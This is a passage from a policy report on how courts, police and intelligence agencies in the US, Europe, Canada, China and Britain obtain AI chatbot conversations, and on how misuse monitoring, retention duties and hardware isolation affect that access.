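The Stored Communications Act (SCA), passed in 1986, sets the rules for criminal investigations. It treats content data (prompts, responses and uploaded files) differently from non-content data, such as names and payment details:

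- With a subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval, investigators can get basic account information, including a name, an address, payment details and login times.
- For most other non-content records they need a court order, and a judge must find specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant to the investigation.
- For content they generally need a search warrant. A judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what they may search.

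The SCA's text lets investigators get some stored content with less than a warrant. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution requires a warrant for emails held by a provider, and technology companies have commonly insisted on one since.

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act (SCA) long before chatbots existed, but Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it covers them. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the exchange between a person's browser and a website's server as an electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end. The SCA defines content to include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and courts have applied this definition to search queries and text typed into web forms. Prompts and responses therefore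 seem to qualify too. The law also covers material that a computer creates by processing what a customer sent, which describes a chatbot's reply fairly well.

Federal agencies also seem to treat AI conversations as content under the Stored Communications Act (SCA). The Homeland Security agent who sought ChatGPT data in 2025 cited the SCA's provisions on content, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may have copied the citations from a template for email warrants, and the Grok warrant is sealed, so these cases are only modest evidence of a government position.

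Misuse monitoring complicates the argument that the Stored Communications Act (SCA) protects AI conversations. One part of the SCA protects text only if a company holds it solely to provide storage or processing to its customer and may not access it to provide other services. Because an abuse-monitoring log exists partly to protect the provider and the public, a prosecutor could argue that this part doesn't cover it. The user's lawyer could answer that monitoring is part of running the service, or that another part of the SCA applies. If the prosecutor won, the user would have to rely on the Constitution.

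The legal status of classifier scores is also unclear. A flag for chemical weapons reveals what a conversation was about, so it looks like content. But a prosecutor might treat it as an account record, which the government could obtain with a court order that doesn't require probable cause. The distinction could matter a good deal at Anthropic, which may keep scores much longer than the text of conversations.

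OpenAI (2026) requires American authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent to obtain content, and the request must identify the account unambiguously and state the period it covers. xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", without specifying whether a subpoena is enough to obtain someone's chats. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to notify users of a demand unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. Anthropic also encourages agencies that want a business customer's data to ask the customer directly.

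### Finding a person from a prompt

In the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, investigators had prompts and wanted to identify the person who typed them, whereas an ordinary warrant starts with a suspect. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the case. An undercover Homeland Security agent had been chatting with the administrator of several dark web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its responses. The government then asked OpenAI for the name, address, payment data and other conversations of whoever had entered those prompts.

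OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, and the government has arrested a suspect. In *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, an account of a meeting of companies and rights groups, Abdalla (2026) says the request was appropriately scoped and helped solve the case.

A reverse prompt warrant is a demand to identify whoever entered a given prompt. One such warrant was unlikely to expose an innocent person because it quoted distinctive prompts together with long responses, and two users would hardly ever get the same long response. If the prompt were an ordinary question, a warrant of this kind could expose thousands of people.

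Suppose police are investigating a poisoning with a common garden chemical, and they ask OpenAI to identify everyone who asked about it in the previous month. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If one in 100,000 of them had asked, OpenAI would have to name 8,000 people, and at most a few would have had anything to do with the crime. The rest would be people such as gardeners, worried parents and crime novelists. If the demand also covered the API, it might include a chemist who had asked her employer's AI research assistant about the chemical's toxicity. OpenAI would know only the employer and perhaps a pseudonym for her, but the police could ask the employer whose pseudonym it was.

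OpenAI requires requests to identify the account unambiguously, which should rule out a demand like this, but a company's policy doesn't bind a judge. If a judge signed such a warrant, OpenAI would have to ask a court to cancel it, and a gag order might keep the users from learning about it in time to object. Pfefferkorn also worries that prosecutors will look for sympathetic judges, and that some warrants will concern protests, abortion or immigration status.

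Google's experience suggests that demand can grow quickly once investigators know a company will comply. Google received its first geofence warrant, a demand to identify people whose phones were near a certain place, in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and they eventually made up over a quarter of all its US warrants. The change that EFF cites as an example came in July 2025, when Google began storing location histories on users' own devices. An AI company could store saved chats the same way, but it would still have to keep the text off its own servers after answering each prompt, so it would have to give up the monitoring log or move it elsewhere.

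### The Supreme Court's decision in Chatrie

One of those geofence warrants led to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A man had robbed a Virginia credit union in May 2019, and the police had no suspect. They got a warrant for data on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during an hour around the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police picked nine, and Google provided two hours of their movements, including those outside the 150-metre radius. Google then named three people, including Okello Chatrie.

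On 29 June 2026, the court ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count. The majority replied that the Fourth Amendment has no grace period, and that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic.

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, the rule that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. The court created this rule in the 1970s for bank records and dialled phone numbers. The majority refused to apply it to location histories, reasoning that people do not truly share private information with a company just by using ordinary phone features. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have asked whether the records were Chatrie's own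 "papers" or "effects", the Fourth Amendment's terms.

The court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to a lower court. Two justices would have ruled the warrant's later stages invalid because the police chose whom to investigate further without going back to a judge. *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data* notes that a different appeals court had held in 2024 that the Constitution prohibits all geofence warrants. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), it is still unclear whether anyone can draft a valid geofence warrant, and Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing, because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant.

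*Chatrie* makes it much more likely that courts will treat a demand for someone's AI conversations as a search. The majority compared location histories to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. Saved chats seem similar. The government could reply that people deliberately send a prompt to a company for processing, whereas a phone records its location in the background. But people also deliberately send the emails and upload the documents that the majority described as private.

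A user would also have a good argument for protecting the abuse-monitoring log, though it is a slightly harder case. The majority thought it significant that people consult their location history as a kind of journal, and nobody uses a provider's monitoring log that way. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court had already protected phone companies' records of which masts a person's phone connected to, even though the companies keep those records for their own purposes and most customers never see them.

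*Chatrie* is less help with reverse prompt warrants. If obtaining the text is a search, investigators will ordinarily need a warrant, but they had one in both *Chatrie* and the ChatGPT case. Lower courts still have to decide whether a judge can approve a search through everyone's records to find one unknown person. According to NC Criminal Law, the decision may affect warrants to identify people who entered particular search terms, which are the closest existing equivalent to reverse prompt warrants.

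### How often governments ask

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the company's latest figures, and its earlier reports show how quickly the number has risen. Anthropic has published comparable figures for the second half of 2025.

| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 37 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
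| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 22 |

The number of requests to OpenAI grew about 21-fold in two years and more than doubled in the last six months, but it is still very small relative to the number of users. With 800 million weekly users, 309 requests in half a year is about one for every 2.6 million people. Even if the number of users has not grown since, the 794 requests in early 2026 amount to about one per million.

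Companies do not always disclose data when a government requests it. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of non-content requests and 83% of content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for seven of its 20 non-content requests and both of its content requests. We can't tell from these rates which company resists more, since some requests may have produced no data because the agency withdrew them or asked about an account that didn't exist.

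One request can also cover several people. The two content requests to Anthropic concerned eight accounts, while OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in response to 62 requests. Neither company's report for that period separates reverse prompt warrants from ordinary ones or gives the number of conversations handed over, and an account might contain anything from one chat to three years of them.

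These counts leave out much government access. If investigators go directly to a business customer, as Anthropic prefers, the demand will not appear in Anthropic's figures. Google has long reported demands for all its services together, so outsiders cannot tell demands for Gemini data from demands for Gmail data. Companies also contact the authorities themselves. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received.

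Agencies can buy some data instead of demanding it. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes how US agencies buy location, browsing and other records from commercial brokers without a warrant. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that in some cases included the contents of communications. The agencies maintain that the Constitution's warrant requirement applies when they compel a company to produce data, not when they buy it. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic sells conversations to brokers or agencies, but a less careful app that passes questions to their models could collect the same text and sell it. Neither company's count of government requests would include that sale.

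The numbers could also grow faster than the user base as AI products gain access to more personal data. An AI agent connected to someone's email and browser may handle private messages, screenshots and passwords. Abdalla cites a technologist who points out that governments can get this material from the AI company only if the company keeps it and can link it to a user.

### National security demands

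In American intelligence investigations, the FBI can use a National Security Letter to demand limited information about a user's identity without a judge's approval, but it can't demand conversations this way. To obtain conversations, the government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). An ordinary FISA order names or describes one target, and a special court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

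Section 702 of FISA does not require an order for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit procedures to the court, which can approve them for up to a year. Agencies then choose their own targets, who must be foreigners reasonably believed to be outside the United States. The agencies send companies instructions called directives. A company that disobeys a valid directive faces fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025.

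The subjects authorised under FISA Section 702 overlap with what misuse monitoring looks for. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* lists them as terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade. An AI provider's investigators also look for state-backed hackers and people who want help with weapons. Agencies normally designate a target by a phone number or email address, so they would probably ask for a particular account rather than the whole list of flagged users. They might then be able to obtain any flagged text the provider had kept for that account.

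When agencies collect a foreign target's messages, they also collect messages from Americans who correspond with that person. An AI chat usually has only one human participant, so collecting a foreigner's chats should capture fewer Americans' messages than collecting the same person's email. The difference would be smaller if the foreigner had connected an AI agent to an inbox, because the chats could then include emails from Americans.

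In April 2024, Congress widened the definition of companies that must obey Section 702 directives. The definition had mainly covered phone carriers and businesses that provide communications, storage or computing services. Congress added other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. OpenAI and Anthropic probably met the old definition, so the change matters more for a data centre operator or contractor with access to the machines that run someone else's AI service. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* calls for Congress to revise the definition, and one pending bill would narrow it.

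Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives stay in force until they expire. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reportedly approved a one-year authorisation in March that runs until 17 March 2027. A company could challenge a directive in that court, but the lapse of the law alone would be a weak argument. In 2008, the court enforced directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired.

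Several leading members of Congress want to restore the power before a new Congress takes over in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, though its inclusion was still undecided on 18 November. Senator Ron Wyden said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform. He and other critics want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans' communications. The FBI's searches for such communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Under the critics' proposal, agencies could still target users abroad without a warrant.

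If Congress does nothing, after March the government will generally need a separate FISA order for each target. That would benefit a foreign ChatGPT user who interests an intelligence agency but is not an agent of a foreign power.

Companies may report national security demands only in broad ranges. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 demands affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. It might have received none, or almost as many as the 309 requests in its ordinary count. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 demands for all of 2024, after a one-year delay. American law lets companies choose between reporting formats, and the narrower range comes with the longer delay.

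### Other countries' rules

Where a user lives determines which OpenAI company receives a demand. OpenAI's Irish company serves people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and its American company serves almost everyone else. Under OpenAI's policy, Irish police need an order authorised by a judge. Police from other countries generally have to ask the Irish or American authorities for help, though OpenAI may answer a foreign order directly if doing so is consistent with local law and human rights standards.

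When one government asks another for help obtaining data, the process can take months. The United States has tried to speed this up through agreements with countries such as Britain and Australia, whose authorities can send certain orders directly to American companies. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, also lets American investigators demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. Storing conversations in Europe may therefore satisfy a data protection rule without putting them beyond the reach of American investigators.

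The European Union's e-evidence regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 18 August 2026, will speed up requests between member countries by letting an authority in one send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider will normally have ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency, and can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover for failing to comply.

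The regulation sets stricter conditions for obtaining content than for obtaining basic account details. A judge or court must approve an order for content, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or belong to a list that includes terrorism and child abuse offences. In many cross-border cases, the issuing authority must also notify officials in the provider's country, which for OpenAI's European users would usually be Ireland. Those officials can refuse the order on limited grounds, such as a clear breach of fundamental rights.

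It is less certain which AI services the regulation covers. Beyond traditional communications services, it applies to services that let users communicate with each other, and to those that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. A chatbot with years of saved conversations may well qualify. An API with zero data retention (ZDR) is less likely to, and its provider would have little to hand over even if it did.

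China gives its authorities broader powers with fewer outside checks. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when police or state security bodies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. Those bodies must follow "strict" approval procedures, but the law does not require a warrant from an independent judge. The law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts without the Chinese government's permission.

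It is unknown how often Chinese agencies use these powers on AI companies. Foreign users of DeepSeek's own app still have good reason to be cautious, because a promise from the company would offer little protection against a demand from state security. If an American company instead downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own machines, the prompts need not reach the Chinese developer, and American law would govern most demands for them.

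A European user could probably challenge an improper order in court, and an American company can publish at least a rough count of the orders it receives. A user in China is much less likely to learn that an agency has read a conversation. Deleting text is therefore especially valuable where the law offers little protection, though governments can also forbid deletion.

### What governments gain from monitoring

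Most of the government demands OpenAI has reported would probably have been possible without misuse monitoring. In the first half of 2026, 78% were for non-content data, such as names and payment details, which a company needs to run accounts and collect payment. Monitoring adds to this data when a provider asks users for a passport or a selfie as a safety measure.

The administrator in the 2025 case used ChatGPT often, and if he saved his conversations, investigators could have found them without an abuse-monitoring log. Monitoring matters more when a suspect has deleted a chat that a classifier flagged, because the provider may still have a copy.

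For business customers on an API, timing matters more. In *Chatrie*, the police applied for their warrant 25 days after the robbery. If the robber had planned it that morning through an app built on OpenAI's API, a 30-day log would still have held the text. After two months, the text would have been gone unless investigators had asked OpenAI to preserve it in time. A 30-day log therefore mostly helps investigators who move quickly, but flagged text is kept long enough to help those who take a year.

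Monitoring may also make reverse prompt warrants easier to carry out. If a provider has tools that compare prompts across customers, investigators could ask it to use those tools to find everyone who entered a certain phrase. A provider that could look up text only by account could at least tell a judge that such a search would be difficult. In 2025, OpenAI evidently had some way to find an account from a prompt, but it has not said whether this relied on its monitoring systems or on an ordinary search of saved chats.

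Misuse monitoring probably supplies a small share of what governments obtain today, since most of their requests concern account details and the known cases involve consumer chatbots. That share could grow much larger if investigators turn to business services, where the monitoring log may be the provider's only copy of a conversation, or start asking for flagged users as a group. Providers could make the share easier to estimate by reporting how many of their disclosures included text or flags held only for monitoring.

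## Orders and duties that widen what is kept or reported

Investigators with a warrant can get only the text that the provider still has. Courts and lawmakers can make a provider keep conversations it would otherwise delete, and can press it to report what it finds in them. Some of these demands have nothing to do with misuse of AI, including the largest so far, which came from a copyright case.

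### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued a preservation order requiring OpenAI to set aside all the output logs it would normally have erased, including chats that users had deleted themselves. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court reasoned that even short-lived data can be critical evidence once a lawsuit has begun, and that it was too early to judge whether the burden on OpenAI was proportionate.

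According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. It also did not affect ZDR customers, because OpenAI had none of their text to preserve.

The court order was in force from 13 May to 26 September, so OpenAI's API log, which normally covered 30 days, could grow to about 166 days of text. OpenAI kept the log to find misuse, but the court made it evidence about copyright.

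OpenAI and the news outlets agreed to end the chat-preservation order in October 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and keep saving the output of certain accounts. OpenAI said that month that only a small legal and security team could open the stored data. Someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 may have assumed it was gone while OpenAI still had a copy.

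The newspapers also wanted to read conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and API customers. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang refused, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. Stein found that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the chats' relevance. OpenAI had to anonymise the chats before handing them over. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s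 Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

These numbers are far larger than the 84 accounts whose content OpenAI gave to governments in the second half of 2025. But the 20 million chats dated from well before the preservation order, so users had presumably saved them. Ending misuse monitoring would not have protected them. Anonymising the chats helps, though a person who pastes in a CV or describes an unusual illness may still be recognisable.

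Smaller lawsuits can also lead to the disclosure of chats. In April, OpenAI (2026) published instructions for lawyers who want a user's data in a civil case. OpenAI may object if the lawyers have not first tried to get the data from the user, and it notifies users before disclosure when legally possible and appropriate. Its published counts cover only government requests, so outsiders can't tell how often it discloses data in civil cases.

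### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

An automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 for possible violent intentions and passed it to human reviewers. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered telling the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* adds that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, and that some wanted to contact the police but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm campaigning on the case, so its description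 needs some caution. OpenAI's policy at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" for a report to the police, and the company judged that the account did not meet this standard.

After the police named the attacker, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, despite its system for detecting banned users who return. It gave the police this account too. The provincial government complained that OpenAI had not mentioned its concerns about her when it met provincial officials the day after the shooting, at a meeting arranged beforehand (Seek Your Sounds).

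OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canadian ministers on 26 February that the company had consulted mental health and policing experts several months earlier and loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police (O'Leary, 2026). A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer the account. She said that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June if the new criteria had applied then. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds at which the classifiers raise a flag. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police.

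If OpenAI loosened its criteria before the shooting, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary does not mention whether it did. Rechecking those accounts would require OpenAI to keep flagged conversations for many months, which is a better argument for storing flagged conversations than for storing everyone's text for 30 days.

### Why a ban may not be enough

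The case for telling the police is strong, because banning a dangerous person's account leaves that person free to act. They could open another account, use a competitor's chatbot or stop using AI altogether, and the one organisation that knew about the warning signs would no longer be monitoring them.

The police can also combine a warning with information the company doesn't have. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said after the attack that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A report of violent chats could have meant much more to those officers than it did to a reviewer in California. They could have made enquiries without arresting anyone, and many people would accept an unnecessary visit for a chance to prevent eight deaths. Many American states already expect therapists to act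 when a patient seriously threatens someone.

No one knows whether a referral would have prevented this attack. It would have come eight months beforehand, and OpenAI has not published the conversations. In September, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce its policies and details of the attacker's interactions with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had asked a court to review that order.

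OpenAI told reporters that referring people to the police too readily could cause distress, for example if officers arrived unannounced at a young person's home. This concern is serious when a company has to apply the same rule to millions of people, even though it is easy to dismiss after a massacre.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them come from people planning violence. A classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 95 conversations and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right.

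Human reviewers therefore have to do most of the work of separating real cases from false flags. If each flag took five minutes to read, the company would need about 105 reviewers on eight-hour shifts every day. Each would read 96 conversations per shift and, on average, see less than one real case. People tend to miss targets that appear so rarely.

Suppose the reviewers still do well, referring 80% of the real cases to the police and only 2% of the false alarms. The table compares this with a stricter classifier, which catches 70% of the real cases but wrongly flags only 0.01% of the rest.

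| Per day | Original classifier | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 95 | 70 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Real cases referred to the police | 76 | 56 |
| Innocent conversations referred | About 200 | About 20 |

With the original classifier, about 73,000 referrals a year would be mistaken, nearly three-quarters of the total. The stricter classifier would cut mistaken referrals by 90% but miss another 20 real cases a day. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because the remaining false alarms would be the ones that look most serious, and reviewers would find them harder to clear.

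These figures are invented, and the true number of people planning violence could be much lower. If 10 million conversations included one such person instead of 100, the number of false alarms would hardly change.

Looking at a person's other conversations would help the reviewers but would not prevent every error. A crime novelist, someone with intrusive thoughts, or a victim of abuse who fantasises about revenge might trigger the classifier every day for a year. A police visit could frighten these people, and it could be dangerous for anyone in a mental health crisis. They might also stop confiding in a chatbot that had been encouraging them to get help.

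Flagging also affects the people whom reviewers clear. If the provider kept flagged text for two years, as Anthropic may, it would accumulate about 7.3 million innocent conversations that this classifier had flagged as violent. A government or thief who obtained them could do a lot of damage.

The calculation is a strong argument against sending flags straight to the police, but a much weaker one against referring the Tumbler Ridge account, because a case that has worried several experienced reviewers is far more likely to be real than an ordinary flag. A sensible company would probably refer a few such cases and accept that some of those referrals will be mistaken.

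### Canada's response

SOFX noted in April that no Canadian law required OpenAI to report the account. In September, British Columbia announced that it was suing OpenAI in California for failing to notify the police (Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026)). The province also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). Such lawsuits could push companies to refer more people to the police, since a company is much more likely to face a large claim if a user it didn't report kills someone than if a report leads to an unnecessary police visit.

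The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. It covers large chatbot services as well as social media. Several sections of the version published by the Parliament of Canada affect monitoring:

- A new regulator must issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP of content suggesting that someone may kill or seriously injure another person.
- Companies must disclose any criteria they use for notifying the police, and how often they do so.
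- If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or serious violence, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans.
- Companies must keep the records needed to determine whether they are complying.

The bill does not create a general duty to report users to the police, but the guidelines could still produce many more referrals. They would apply where there are reasonable grounds to suspect a risk, which seems a lower standard than the imminent and credible risk that OpenAI requires.

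The bill also states that companies need not proactively search for harmful content. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil-liberties group, thinks this will make little difference. In an Epoch Times article, he argues that a chatbot cannot interrupt the right conversations unless the company monitors all of them, and that penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will encourage companies to report doubtful cases.

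Neilson is right that software would have to assess every message, though most large services already do this. A chatbot could also interrupt a conversation without anyone storing it. The record-keeping duty is more likely to increase retention, because a company might keep the conversation to prove that its chatbot had responded properly. Parliament could prevent this by specifying that a record of the interruption is enough.

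The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy has a different objection to relying on police reports, which is that they are made only when harm is already imminent. It says lawmakers could do more by regulating how companies design chatbots and assess their risks. Bill C-34 tries to do some of both. As of 5 December, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026)).

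### Reporting duties in the United States

American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material and to preserve what they report for a year. OpenAI made 126,597 reports under this law in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day.

The law on abuse images is an imperfect model for other kinds of misuse because these images are easier to identify than violent plans. A company can compare an image with a list of known ones, and possessing the image is usually a crime in itself. A violent message might be a plan, a joke or part of a novel.

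The law also does not require companies to look for the material. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, so a company that chooses to scan its users' files can report what it finds. If the government required the scanning, or encouraged it strongly enough, a court could treat the company as a government agent. The scan would need the same justification as a police search, usually a warrant, and no judge could reasonably issue one for every user. A defendant could ask the court to exclude the evidence, so requiring companies to scan might make convictions harder to obtain.

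Courts have upheld the reporting law because it avoids this problem. De Mello Barreto quotes a federal appeals court's explanation that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". He also points out that a company that must report only what it discovers may decide not to look. Customers with ZDR would make that choice easier.

Lawmakers could instead require companies to keep records and let investigators obtain them with a warrant. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 does something similar for banks, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. De Mello Barreto argued that the law survived partly because it covered particular kinds of transactions, the records had a clear connection to law enforcement, and the government still needed legal process to see them. He doubted that a rule covering all AI conversations would survive as easily, because they reveal far more than bank records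 do. *Chatrie*, which the court decided more than a year later, strengthens that doubt. A duty to keep only conversations that suggest someone is building a biological weapon would be more likely to be upheld.

No federal law requires AI companies to keep ordinary users' conversations, and no bill from 2026 appears to have changed that. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. Those reports concern model failures and dangers, so a developer can usually file them without handing over a user's chats.

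### Logging rules and identity checks

The European Union's AI Act requires logs mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must automatically record events while they run, and the companies that supply and use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

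An ordinary chatbot is not automatically high-risk, and the Act does not require logs to contain every prompt in full. But an employer with ZDR that built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's API would have to keep its own logs for six months, even if OpenAI kept nothing.

Canada is considering a broader rule for metadata, which is information about a communication other than its content. Geist (2026) reports in *Doubling Down on Metadata* that a Senate committee finished reviewing Bill C-22 on 25 November without removing the requirement to retain metadata. Senators rejected an amendment that would have limited the duty to data that companies already collect. A senior RCMP officer told them it was a problem if a provider said that collecting metadata did not fit its business model. It is unclear whether the rule would apply to AI services. If it did, a provider that deleted every prompt could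 still have to record who used the service and when.

Identity checks can add another sensitive record. The GUARD Act, which US senators introduced in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages. Canada's Bill C-34 requires age checks on services that provide pornography, including chatbots, but a company must destroy the information as soon as the check is finished. Without that safeguard, someone who stole a chatbot's records could match an intimate conversation to a passport.

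### Britain's order to Apple

A government can also stop a company from offering a design that keeps data out of the government's reach. In January 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups in its iCloud storage service. It used a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants. The Washington Post revealed the order the following month.

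The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts backups with keys held only on the user's devices. Apple can't read these backups, so it can't give them to the police. If a user leaves the feature off, Apple holds the keys to most of the backup and can comply with a warrant. Apple refused to build a way around the encryption and instead stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain in February 2025. It said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off.

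The first order reportedly covered users around the world, and American officials objected. In August 2025, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. But the Financial Times reported in October that the British government had issued a new order in September, limited to British users' data. Britain does not normally confirm or deny such notices, and a company that receives one may not reveal it, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the second order is still in force.

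CALEA, by contrast, does not let American police dictate a carrier's design. Canada may move closer to the British approach with Bill C-22, which would let the government require electronic service providers to build surveillance capabilities, except where the changes would create a "systemic vulnerability". The Senate committee tightened the definition of that term, but Geist notes that the definition still excludes risks affecting only people under a warrant. The government could therefore argue that a weakness aimed at one suspect is not systemic.

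An AI provider could face a similar order if it encrypted stored chats with keys that only the customer held. It could refuse and withdraw the feature, as Apple did, but its British customers would lose the protection either way. A provider would find it harder to comply secretly if customers could check for themselves which software was reading their conversations.

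## Whether hardware isolation can keep conversations unreadable

Users can check which software reads their conversations if the provider runs it in a trusted execution environment. This is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read what runs in it. The hardware can produce a remote attestation, a signed proof of which software is running inside. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this setup separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. A provider could run its safety classifiers in the same isolated area and let out only the answer and a short warning.

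### One request inside the hardware

Suppose the chemist's question went to a service of this kind:

1. The server starts the software in the isolated area. The processor calculates a measurement, a checksum that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a key that the chip maker vouches for.
2. The chemist's device checks the signature, whether the chip has recent security fixes, and whether the measurement matches an approved version of the software. The device also sends a random number that the signed report must include, so that nobody can reuse an old report. If a check fails, the device sends nothing more.
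3. The device encrypts the question so that only a key held inside the isolated area can open it. The machines that route the request see scrambled text.
4. The software decrypts the question and passes it to the model, which may run on a separate AI chip with similar protections. A safety classifier reads the question and the answer there.
5. The software encrypts the answer, returns it and deletes the text. If the provider monitors misuse, the software may also send it a limited signal, such as a category and a severity.

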